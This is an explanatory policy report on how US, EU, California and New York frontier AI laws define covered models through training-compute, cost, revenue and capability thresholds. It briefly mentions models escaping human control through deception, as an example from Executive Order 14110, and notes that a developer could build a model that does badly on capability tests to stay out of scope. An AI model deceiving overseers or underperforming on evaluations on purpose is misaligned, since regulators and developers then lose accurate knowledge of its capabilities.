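# How domestic frontier AI laws defined the models they cover

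## What a legal definition of a frontier model has to do

Frontier AI laws place safety duties on the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Governments have made five notable attempts since 2023: US Executive Order 14110, one chapter of the European Union's much wider AI Act, California's SB 1047 and SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act. All five aimed these duties at a small number of developers, so each needed a definition of the models and companies it covered that was precise enough for a lawyer to apply to a particular company.

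The definition has to be narrow in large part because the duties are demanding. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in the AGORA database of AI laws). *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) lists the heavier EU duties: notifying the European Commission, evaluating the model, reducing its risks, reporting serious incidents, and securing the model against theft and attack. Unlike a big laboratory, a university group or a ten-person startup usually can't staff a team for this. Regulators also have limited capacity to read what companies send in. In SB 53, California's legislature said it wanted warning of serious risks from the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind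 the frontier".

Drafters want some duties to apply before a model exists, which makes the definition harder to write. Executive Order 14110, for example, required companies to tell the government about planned training as well as training under way. Before a model is trained, nobody knows what it will be able to do. A developer can test for a dangerous ability, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, only once the model is at least partly trained, and Heim and Koessler judged forecasts of capability to be highly unreliable. Even finished models can have unexpected capabilities. The preamble to the AI Act, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*, acknowledges that people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better after it goes on the market.

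So drafters look for a stand-in that a developer can know early and an outsider can check. SB 53 is unusually explicit about what makes a good one. Each year, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions. It must consider, among other things, whether a person can tell before training that the law will apply, how complicated the determination is, and whether anyone other than the developer can verify it.

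### Training compute

All five instruments use training compute in some form as a stand-in. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP. One FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication. It is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. In Heim and Koessler's example, an Nvidia A100 chip running for a week at its peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. The EU's threshold is 10^25 FLOP, or about 53,000 such chip-weeks. In practice, more chip-weeks are needed because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, puts the speed achieved in language-model training at 20 to 60 percent of the peak.

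Nobody has to count the operations one at a time. A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters, and it learns from text that developers have cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). Running one token forward through the model to get a prediction takes about two operations per parameter. Working backwards from the error, to find how each parameter should change, takes about four more. That makes six operations per parameter for every token, and so:

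C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.

Meta's Llama Team (2024), in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, published both inputs for its largest model, Llama 3.1 405B. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This estimate matches Meta's own figure. It is nearly four times the EU's threshold and well under half of the 10^26 threshold in the American instruments. To reach 10^26 with a model of the same size, Meta would have needed to train on about 41 trillion tokens. Erben and colleagues also report a more careful calculation of 4.06 × 10^25, which allows for the extra work of processing long texts. The gap of about 6 percent matters only to a developer whose model is very close to a threshold.

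Training compute can also be estimated by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the length of the run and the share of peak speed achieved. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak of roughly 10^15 operations per second. At 40 percent of peak, they would take about 67 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations. If Meta had rented those chips, the cloud company could have made a similar estimate from its own records, without seeing the model.

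Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only some of the parameters process any given token, and only those belong in the formula. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data that uses the same approximation, lists Trinity Large with 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, and 17 trillion training tokens. Its training compute comes to 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, far below the EU's line. Multiplying by all 400 billion parameters would give 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP and put it in the same class as Llama 3.1 405B.

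Developers first pre-train a model on a very large amount of text, then post-train it to follow instructions and to get better at particular skills. Much of post-training is fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on additional data, and anyone who has a copy of the parameters can do it. Heim and Koessler report that fine-tuning usually takes around 1 percent as much compute as pre-training. The share can be higher now. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that post-training took about 20 percent of the compute for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. Even so, Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training methods can improve a model as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute would.

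Distillation is another shortcut, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one so that it gains similar abilities with a fraction of the compute. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes only 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, about a fourteenth of the EU's threshold, however capable the larger model was. For a law that counts operations, fine-tuning and distillation both raise the question of how much of the original model's compute to attribute to the new one.

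### Four kinds of test

A compute test covers a model once its training compute exceeds a stated number of operations. A major advantage is that the test can be applied early, because large runs need planning. Erben and colleagues estimate that a developer typically knows one to three weeks before the final pre-training begins that a model will cross a given threshold. The developer has the exact figures, though a cloud provider can check them roughly.

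Heim and Koessler favour compute tests but call training compute "a very crude proxy for risk". Compute is loosely related to a model's prediction error, which is loosely related to its abilities, which are loosely related to the danger it poses. How loose these relationships are is a disputed empirical question. A compute test will therefore cover some large models that are harmless and miss some small ones that are dangerous. As training methods improve, developers get the same abilities from fewer operations, so more capable models fall below a fixed threshold. Cheaper chips also let less wealthy developers afford to train models above it.

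A cost test sets its threshold in dollars spent on compute. At any one moment this is nearly equivalent to a threshold in operations. Heim and Koessler priced a run of 10^26 operations at about $70 million in 2024, assuming an optimistic rent of $1.80 an hour for an H100 and leaving out staff and everything beyond the final large run. But compute gets cheaper, and they cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years for machine-learning chips. On those figures $100 million, the sum in SB 1047, bought about 1.4 × 10^26 operations in 2024 and would buy about twice as many two years later. A fixed cost test therefore tends to exclude larger models over time, which is better for protecting startups from regulation than for guarding against weapons risks. A developer can apply the test using its budget before training and its bills afterwards. If the developer owns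 its chips, it has no rental bill for the run, so the law has to supply a price for the compute.

A revenue test applies to the company rather than the model. SB 53 uses gross revenue in the preceding calendar year, so a company can tell whether it meets the test before a training run starts, without any work by engineers. Listed companies publish the figure, and private companies' accountants and the tax authorities have it. A revenue test alone would cover supermarkets, so drafters use it to narrow the group that a compute test has already selected. In July 2025, a California State Assembly committee proposed a $100 million revenue threshold for SB 53, saying it would avoid overburdening smaller startups. The final threshold is $500 million and includes affiliates' revenue, so a small subsidiary of a very large company still counts as large. The test misses a company that has raised billions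 from investors but sold almost nothing. California's legislators recognized at least part of this problem, acknowledging in SB 53's findings that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that the state may then need another law.

Only a capability test directly measures what the model can do, which is what lawmakers care about. It might cover any model that gives expert-level help with a chemical weapon or, as in the EU AI Act, any general-purpose model that matches the most advanced ones. But developers can apply it only during or after training, and they hold nearly all the information. Outsiders need skill, time and access to the model. Heim and Koessler warned in 2024 that regulators might lack the expertise and that no mature industry of independent testers existed.

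Capability tests probably err mostly by missing abilities. Failing to find an ability does not prove that the model lacks it. Small changes in the wording of a question can change the result considerably, and a company that wants to stay out of scope can choose lenient tests or build a model that does badly on them. To make testing more consistent, one proposal in the European Commission's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* would reduce a model's scores on a varied set of benchmarks, or standardised tests, to a simple overall measure of capability, but this would still require a trained model to test.

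Heim and Koessler would use compute as a first filter to decide which models deserve attention, and capability to decide which safeguards those models need. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) contains much the same advice, with a warning against basing high-stakes decisions directly on compute thresholds.

### Three recurring drafting choices

When a definition has more than one test, whether they are joined by "and" or "or" matters as much as the thresholds. SB 53 uses "and" for its heaviest duties, which apply only to a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations and also meets the revenue threshold. Executive Order 14110 used "or", applying its reporting duties to models above 10^26 operations or to models above 10^23 trained mainly on biological sequence data. The EU's compute threshold is also one of several alternatives, because the Commission can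 designate a model on other grounds even if its compute falls short. Under "and", a developer that falls below either threshold is exempt, so the law misses every developer that either test wrongly excludes. Under "or", meeting one test is enough, so the law covers every developer that either test wrongly includes.

Drafters also choose whether to attach duties to the model or to the company. The EU attaches its extra duties to the model, so a provider must meet them for each model in the systemic-risk class. SB 53 mixes the two. Any frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, but only a large one must maintain a safety framework. Attaching duties to the company lets a law count totals across its models. According to Mondaq's legal commentary *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the original RAISE Act defined a "large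 developer" as one that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models. Focusing on the company also makes it less of a problem to decide when an updated model has become a new one, which Erben and colleagues expect to get harder.

A legal definition also has to settle who may change the threshold. Executive Order 14110 told the Secretary of Commerce to update its technical conditions regularly, and the EU AI Act lets the Commission amend the threshold by delegated act, which changes details of a law without reopening the whole of it. California moved away from delegating this power. In 2024 an Assembly committee wanted a new state agency to be able to update SB 1047's definition of a covered model from 2027. By September 2025, according to a later Assembly analysis, legislators had removed from SB 53 the Attorney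 General's power to adjust the definition of a developer and replaced it with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology, which do not bind the legislature.

An agency can change a compute threshold faster than a legislature can, but companies then have less certainty about next year's rules. It is also unclear whether the threshold should go up or down. More efficient training is a reason to lower it. Better evidence that models of a given size are safe would be a reason to raise it, as would a regulator having more models than it can examine. Heim and Koessler mention a threshold that adjusts automatically, such as one set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run at any given time. None of the five instruments has a compute threshold of that kind.

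### The five instruments by date

- **Executive Order 14110 (United States).** President Biden signed it on 30 October 2023. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025.
- **AI Act (European Union).** It entered into force on 1 August 2024. The duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025.
- **SB 1047 (California).** The legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.
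- **SB 53 (California).** Governor Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. The law firm ZwillGen gives 1 January 2026 as the date it took effect.
- **RAISE Act (New York).** The legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025. She signed a chapter amendment, a follow-up bill agreed with the legislature, on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

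## Executive Order 14110: a capability definition with an interim line at 10^26 operations

The earliest of the five, President Biden's order of 30 October 2023, contains two tests. Section 3(k) defines a class of models mainly by what they can do. Section 4.2(b) sets a few interim numerical thresholds, to apply until the Department of Commerce set its own. In practice, these thresholds determined who had to report to the government.

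### The definition in section 3(k)

The order's term is "dual-use foundation model". Officials usually call a technology dual-use when it has both civilian and military applications. In the official text, the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), a model has to meet five conditions:

- It "is trained on broad data". This leaves out systems built for one job, such as reading X-rays.
- It "generally uses self-supervision", meaning that it learns by predicting missing or upcoming pieces of its data, without people labelling the examples. Large language models start out this way.
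- It "contains at least tens of billions of parameters". Whether the floor is 10 billion or 20 billion, the order doesn't say.
- It "is applicable across a wide range of contexts", as a chatbot that also writes code and summarises contracts would be.
- It "exhibits, or could be easily modified to exhibit, high levels of performance" on tasks that seriously endanger national security, the economy, or public health or safety.

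The order gives three examples of such tasks: making it much easier for non-experts to design or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; automatically finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities across many targets; and escaping human control through deception. "Such as" comes before the list, so other dangers could count too.

The first four conditions describe a large general-purpose model, and only the last is about danger. The parameter floor can exclude a dangerous model. A distilled model with 8 billion parameters, for example, falls outside the definition on size alone.

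A developer couldn't avoid the definition by training its model to refuse harmful requests, because the end of section 3(k) made clear that models were covered even if they had technical safeguards against misuse. The phrase "could be easily modified" has a similar effect, because someone who steals a model's parameters can fine-tune away the refusals and run the model without the filters on the company's own service.

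The fifth condition is hard for a company to apply. The order set no benchmark for "high levels of performance" and named nobody to settle doubtful cases, and a developer still planning a training run could only guess whether its model would qualify. The reporting duty in section 4.2(a) therefore applied to companies developing, or "demonstrating an intent to develop", *potential* dual-use foundation models. Section 4.2(b) required the Secretary of Commerce to define, and regularly update, the technical conditions that determined which models and computing clusters companies had to report.

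### The interim numbers

Until Commerce did so, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Counting integer operations closed a possible loophole, since a developer could otherwise have stayed under the threshold by doing some of the arithmetic in whole numbers.

The interim thresholds applied to "any model" above them, so while they were in force, the definition in section 3(k) had very little effect on who had to report. Companies had to report a model trained with more than 10^26 operations even if it was harmless. But a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations could give expert help with nerve agents, meet every part of the definition, and still fall outside the reporting duty.

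For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower. Such data consists of DNA, RNA or protein sequences, and a model trained on it learns to predict or design genes and proteins. The sections of the order that define and apply the test give no reason for the lower threshold. A fairly natural one is that nearly all of a biological model's training compute goes to biology, which comes up in the order's first example of danger, while most of a general model's compute goes to other subjects, such as French grammar and Python. Specialised models also tend to be much smaller, so a single threshold of 10^26 would probably have missed all of them.

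The lower threshold applied to much smaller developers. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 price, a training run of 10^23 operations cost around $70,000, which a university laboratory could afford. The threshold was also hard to reconcile with section 3(k), because a model trained on protein sequences hasn't learned from broad data, isn't useful across a wide range of contexts, and may have far fewer than tens of billions of parameters. The order doesn't define "primarily", so a developer could have mixed its sequences with an equal amount of ordinary text and argued that the higher threshold applied.

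The third threshold applied to computing clusters, the groups of linked machines on which developers train models. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large enough cluster had to report its location and total computing power. A cluster counted if its machines were in a single data centre and connected by network links of over 100 gigabits per second, and if it had a theoretical maximum speed of 10^20 operations per second.

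That speed corresponds to roughly 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. A cluster of that size would reach 10^26 operations in about 12 days at its theoretical maximum speed, or 29 days at a more realistic 40 percent of that. The 16,384 chips that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B come to a sixth of the cluster threshold, but they could have reached 10^26 operations in about six months. So a company could train a reportable model on a cluster too small to report. The cluster test added early notice of who could train such models quickly, including cloud companies that might never develop one.

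Section 4.2(c) also used 10^26, for foreign customers of American cloud companies. It directed Commerce to propose regulations requiring cloud companies to report any foreign person using their machines to train a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity. The interim test here required both that the model take more than 10^26 operations and that the customer train it on a cluster that met the threshold above, so a foreign customer who rented a smaller cluster for longer would not have met the test.

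### Why 10^26

The order gives no reason for setting the threshold at 10^26 operations. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency in charge of the reports, wrote in the Federal Register (2024) that the threshold "currently exceeds all or virtually all models in use". It cited a survey of large models by the research group Epoch AI, and estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the model and cluster thresholds.

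BIS was writing ten months after the order, so probably no model in general use had passed 10^26 operations in 2023. BIS's wording allows for an exception, and it doesn't cover models that companies had trained but not released.

Even so, the drafters had set the threshold above nearly every existing model, so it would first affect companies planning the next generation. This suited a duty to report planned training. The drafters also seem to have chosen all three thresholds by order of magnitude, without precise calculation. Each is a round power of ten, and a cluster exactly at its threshold, running at its theoretical maximum, would reach the threshold for models in exactly a million seconds. This is an inference from the arithmetic, and the drafters may have had other reasons.

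The 10^26 threshold lasted longer than the order. California copied it into SB 1047, as noted on Inside Global Tech, the law firm Covington's blog, and developers have since trained models above it.

### A duty to report and nothing more

The order based its reporting requirement on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president take steps to ensure that American industry can supply the national defence. One provision allows the president to demand reports and records, including for studies of what American industry can produce. An earlier executive order had delegated this power to the Department of Commerce.

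BIS had to explain how AI models relate to defence production. It argued that manufacturers of military equipment, satellites and cybersecurity software already use AI models, and that dual-use foundation models could make these products considerably more capable. BIS said the government therefore needed to know how many companies were building such models, how reliable and secure the models were, and whether an adversary could use them to develop weapons.

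Companies had to report on their current and planned training, on who held the model's parameters and how the parameters were protected, and on the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to draw out flaws and dangerous abilities. Section 4.2(a) did not stop companies from training or releasing models. The law firm Dorsey's *AI Models and Computing Clusters Reporting* (2024) made the same point about the rule that BIS later proposed, and added that the reported information could lead to further regulation.

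A rough definition was good enough largely because a company wrongly included by the test only had to fill in forms. BIS put the total burden at 5,000 hours a year, or about 333 hours each for 15 companies. The penalty for not reporting was a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison, according to Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024). If the same test had required a licence before release, wrongly including a harmless model above 10^26 operations would have been a much more serious mistake. Limiting the duty to reporting did not make the opposite error less serious, since the government would hear nothing about a dangerous model below the threshold.

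In the first round of reporting, companies also did not have to interpret the definition alone. On 26 January 2024, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models.

### The proposed rule of September 2024

BIS then proposed to replace the one-off survey with regular reports. Its proposal repeated the definition in section 3(k) and kept the threshold of 10^26 operations, but a company would have to notify BIS of "any AI model training run" above that threshold. BIS would use the capability definition only afterwards, in the questions it sent.

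| | Order, October 2023 | Proposed rule, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General models | More than 10^26 operations | Any training run of more than 10^26 operations |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations | Separate survey to follow |
| Cluster speed, per second | 10^20 operations | More than 10^20 operations, "without sparsity" |
| Cluster network | Over 100 Gbit/s | Over 300 Gbit/s |
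| Cluster location | A single data centre | No condition |

Without the location condition, an owner could no longer avoid reporting by spreading machines over several buildings. The faster network requirement excluded some slower clusters. "Without sparsity" leaves out the extra speed that some chips gain by skipping zeros, which manufacturers may include in advertised figures. BIS also specified that multiplying two numbers and adding a third counts as two operations. The formula of six operations per parameter per token already assumes this, but a company could otherwise have counted them as one operation and halved its total.

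By the 15th of January, April, July and October, a company would tell BIS about any run above the threshold that it was conducting or planned to conduct in the next six months. It would then have 30 days to answer BIS's questions. For seven quarters after a report, it would have to either declare anything new or confirm that there was nothing to declare. The six-month window also clarified how to handle planned training, which the order covered even though its interim threshold was for a model that "was trained" with a given amount of compute. The duty would apply to American companies, universities and individuals, as well as anyone located in the United States.

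The proposal was less clear about what a training run is. It defined one as any process by which a model learns from data, and named both pre-training and fine-tuning, without specifying whether to add their operations together. A developer that used 9 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 2 × 10^25 for fine-tuning would have either one run above the threshold or two below it. CCIA (2024), a trade association for computer and internet companies, objected to the unclear definition and asked BIS to list activities that didn't count. CCIA and SIIA (2024), which represents software and information companies, both wanted consistent rules for counting compute, based on principles from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

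Neither association asked for a different number. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *CTEC Comments AI Models Computing Commerce Final* (2024) didn't discuss the threshold. The three objected mainly to the schedule. They said BIS had underestimated the work involved, and they wanted reports once a year, or at most twice.

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, criticized the threshold in its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* (2024), arguing that compute is a poor measure of risk and could overlook high-performing models trained with less of it. The Center recommended performance-based thresholds that would change as capabilities did, and noted that draft guidelines from the AI Safety Institute, also part of Commerce, already assessed models by capability. It was also concerned about open-source projects, where many informal contributors may work on a model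 and it's often unclear who "owns" or "possesses" it.

Groups more concerned about AI risk accepted a compute threshold but didn't want it to stay fixed. MIRI's *Response to BIS AI Reporting Requirements RFC* (2024) asked for regular updates to the threshold to keep pace with better algorithms, fine-tuning and other post-training methods. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) supported computing power as an "interim and evolving threshold".

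The Center for Data Innovation's alternative would not have worked for planned training, which the quarterly notices were also meant to cover. Palisade Research's *Response to DOC Proposed AI Reporting* suggested a rule that would have worked alongside the compute test, requiring companies to tell BIS within five days about any major gain in capability with imminent consequences for national defence. That could have covered some gains that can't be predicted from a count of operations, at least at companies already within the scheme.

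### Revocation

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, through Executive Order 14148, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In Executive Order 14179 (Federal Register, 2025), he told his advisers to review everything that agencies had done under the old order. The reporting rule was still a proposal in the last version collected for AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), dated November 2024. It is unclear whether BIS formally withdrew the proposal, but the instruction behind it had been revoked. The Center for AI Policy had urged Congress to authorise the reports explicitly, which would have made them harder for a new president to end.

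In its last days, the Biden administration also used 10^26 in an export rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, which took effect on 13 January 2025. The rule required licences to export the weights, or parameters, of the most advanced models, with compliance due from 15 May, according to GAO's *B-337935*. Faegre Drinker (2025) describes the controlled models as closed-weight models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so a model whose developer had published its weights was exempt at any size. A company wrongly covered by the rule would have needed permission to send its own model abroad, a heavier consequence than paperwork. Commerce announced on 13 May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, and Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) reported that officials had been told not to enforce it. By mid-2026 Commerce had still not removed it from the Code of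 Federal Regulations, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026).

The federal government has since returned to a capability test, this time for a voluntary scheme. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks companies to give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order doesn't define the term but, as the Congressional Research Service explains, tells agencies to develop a classified benchmarking process that identifies such models by their cyber capabilities. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* later reported that the administration had finished the framework, had no plans to publish it, and had apparently left out open-weight models. Companies outside the process therefore have no public threshold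 to check their models against.

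## The EU AI Act: a presumption of systemic risk at 10^25 FLOP

The European Union regulates the most capable models through provisions added late to the AI Act, a much larger law. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal based its rules on what people would use an AI system for, with stricter rules for riskier uses such as hiring. According to the law firm CMS, generative tools such as ChatGPT made that approach look insufficient. A general-purpose model has no single intended use, so rules based on uses placed few requirements on its developer.

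### How negotiators arrived at a special tier

The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, and the European Parliament had to agree on the final law. By mid-2023 both had proposed rules for general-purpose AI. According to a Council negotiating document, the Council's rules would cover general-purpose systems that might end up in high-risk uses, while Parliament's would cover foundation models, the large models on which developers build such systems.

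A separate tier for the largest models emerged during the negotiations. Gulf News reported in 2023 that negotiators had provisionally backed extra constraints on the biggest systems, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, while trying not to overburden startups. The EU's Digital Services Act already similarly imposed additional duties on very large online platforms.

In an October lobbying paper, Google (2023) asked negotiators to reject a proposed tier for general-purpose systems used "at scale". It wanted binding rules only for systems in high-risk applications, plus a code of practice for developers of the most advanced models. Google also called thresholds based on compute, training data or user numbers unsuitable, but the Act included all three in some form.

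The more serious resistance came from governments. Spain, which held the Council's rotating presidency, had proposed stricter rules for "high-impact" foundation models. Agence Europe's *AI Act, co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models* reported that several member states, including France and Germany, opposed this before a technical meeting on 14 November. Before another meeting on 23 November, Agence Europe's *AI Act, EU Member States to meet on 23 November* described a deadlock, with Italy also opposed.

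The three governments wanted companies to regulate themselves through a code of conduct. The law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023) attributed their position to pressure from domestic AI companies and warned that it could jeopardise the entire Act. The Commission then offered a compromise that kept the tiers but weakened the rules overall.

The provisional deal kept the tier. Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023), relaying a 7 December report by the news site Euractiv, said the deal would automatically class models trained with more than 10^25 operations as "systemic". A new annex would let the Commission's AI Office add others. The political agreement on the whole Act followed on 8 December. The three governments did not get self-regulation, but the final Act gives a large role to a code of practice, as one way for companies to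 show that they meet their legal duties.

The word "systemic" was also new. Kutterer (2024), in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, described the change as a move from "high" to "systemic" risk. The Act uses the term much more broadly than is usual in finance, where it refers to one institution's failure spreading through connected institutions. The Act's meaning includes harm to public health and fundamental rights.

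The Act's preamble explains why negotiators chose compute but not why they set the threshold at 10^25 FLOP. Recital 111 describes compute as one of the relevant approximations for model capability when the Act entered into force, and the figure as only an "initial threshold". The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a Q&A from early 2025, says the threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models, which a handful of companies were then developing.

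In the same document, the Commission estimates that training a model at the threshold costs tens of millions of euros. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 price, renting chips for the final run would cost about $7 million, so the Commission's estimate presumably includes much more than chip rental for that run. Executive Order 14110 had set its threshold ten times higher, above nearly every existing model. The EU's negotiators seem to have wanted a threshold that some existing models already exceeded, judging by their use of GPT-4 as an example.

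### Classification under Article 51

Chapter V of the Act covers all general-purpose AI models, meaning models of significant generality that can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks. The Commission treats training compute above 10^23 FLOP as one sign of such a model. The provider, usually the company that developed the model, must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. These duties apply to any provider that puts a model on the EU market, including providers based outside the EU.

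Article 51 defines a smaller class, "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", whose providers also have heavier safety duties. Open-source models are exempt from much of the documentation, but they lose this exemption if they enter the class. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is above the threshold, but the Act's duties for it start only on 2 August 2027 because Meta released it before August 2025.

The European Commission's *Article 51* provides two ways for a model to enter the class:

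- The model has "high impact capabilities", as shown by appropriate technical tools, including benchmarks.
- The Commission decides that the model has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact. It can do this on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientific experts.

The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. It defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to these capabilities and significantly affects the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

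The definition of systemic risk therefore depends on that of high-impact capabilities, and neither sets a fixed level of danger. Under Executive Order 14110, the test was whether a model could, for example, help a non-expert make a weapon, whereas the EU's definition compares a model with the most advanced ones. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that "systemic risk" has become a proxy for uncertainty about what general-purpose models might do, and that the thresholds fail to give companies clear guidance in advance. He also objects that the Act treats systemic risk as all-or-nothing, although its other rules are graded by risk. His criticism about guidance is strongest for the capability definition, because a company can't tell from the words "most advanced" whether its next model will qualify.

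Article 51(2) gives companies a test that is easier to apply, by presuming that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training compute is greater than 10^25 FLOP. This presumption holds until someone shows that the model lacks those capabilities.

The Act is less clear about models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. A distilled model trained with 7 × 10^23 FLOP that performed as well as the leading models would have high-impact capabilities by definition, so Article 51 would class it as a model with systemic risk. The Commission is supposed to adopt delegated acts specifying the tools and benchmarks for assessing these capabilities, but it had not done so when it published its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) in July of that year. According to a footnote in the guidelines, only the compute threshold and a related rule for modified models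 therefore trigger the duty to notify the Commission.

This reading is narrower than the Act's wording, which requires notification whenever a model has high-impact capabilities. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, so it probably wouldn't contact the developer of the distilled model unless it noticed the model and decided to act.

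### Notification within two weeks

Under *Article 52*, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the requirement or learning that it will. Companies often learn this before training starts because they plan large runs in advance.

The European Commission's guidelines tell providers to estimate total training compute before the large pre-training run. If a company settles on a plan for 3 × 10^25 FLOP on 1 March, its notice is due within two weeks, by 15 March, even if training begins in April. A company whose estimate is below the threshold has to keep monitoring its compute, including after release. If it plans for 9 × 10^24 FLOP and later decides on additional training that will take the total to 1.1 × 10^25, its notice is due within two weeks of when it knows this.

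The notice must state the estimated compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and describe how the company estimated it. This is not much information, but the Commission gets it early enough to discuss safety testing with the company before release.

The European Commission explains in its questions and answers that some duties, including notification, apply during the development of models intended for the market, despite the Act's general exemption for research and development before a model reaches the market.

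### How a provider can rebut the presumption

Article 52(2) allows a provider to argue, when it notifies the Commission, that its model is an exception. The provider bears the burden of proving that the model, "due to its specific characteristics", does not present systemic risks even though it meets the requirement.

The most promising argument is that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. A company might have used 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model that is much less capable than the leading models, perhaps because its methods were inefficient or its data unusual. The European Commission expects the company to support this argument with benchmark results. If the model isn't finished, the company can submit forecasts, for example based on smaller models it has trained in the same way. The Commission also strongly advises including details such as the model's architecture, number of parameters,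 training data and the tools it is likely to use.

The Commission then compares the model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification. It considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold, so a company at 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP probably has an easier case than one at 8 × 10^25. To succeed, the company's arguments must manifestly call the presumption into question, which is hard for a company that has only forecasts. Because these forecasts are unreliable, the companies that notify earliest, as the Act intends, may have the weakest evidence for a rebuttal.

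A provider can also concede that its model has high-impact capabilities but argue that it still presents no systemic risk. Under the guidelines, it can't support this argument with safety measures it has taken or plans to take, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests or filtering its answers. The Commission's view is that the risks still exist despite these measures, and the provider has to keep assessing and reducing them. The measures count towards meeting the provider's safety duties but don't exempt the model from them.

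This makes sense, because if a provider were exempted because of its safeguards, this part of the Act would no longer require it to maintain them. But it leaves providers with very few arguments, since the Act ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities and the guidelines give no example of a model that has these capabilities but poses no systemic risk.

Submitting arguments doesn't suspend the duties. If the Commission intends to reject the arguments, it has to give the provider a draft decision, access to the file and a chance to respond. A rejection confirms that the duties have applied since the model met the condition. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties stop when it informs the provider. Article 52 sets no deadline for this decision, so a provider with a good case could spend months complying before the Commission releases it from the duties.

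Even after an acceptance, the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially or if the information it gave turns out to have been seriously wrong or incomplete. A company that forecast mediocre benchmark scores and then got excellent ones would presumably have to do so. The Commission can then reverse its decision, and it can also designate the model on other grounds.

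### Designation under Annex XIII

The Commission can bring a model into the class without relying on the compute presumption. It has to consider the criteria in Annex XIII:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the amount of compute used for training;
- the kinds of input and output, such as text or images;
- the results of capability evaluations, along with the model's autonomy, its scalability and the tools it can use;
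- its impact on the EU market because of its reach;
- the number of registered end-users.

This list includes a second numerical presumption, that a model has a high impact through its reach once at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU have access to it. This presumption establishes only one of the criteria. Unlike the compute presumption, it doesn't put the model in the class, and nothing changes for the provider until the Commission decides. Having 12,000 business customers for a small model therefore doesn't oblige a company to notify the Commission under Article 52.

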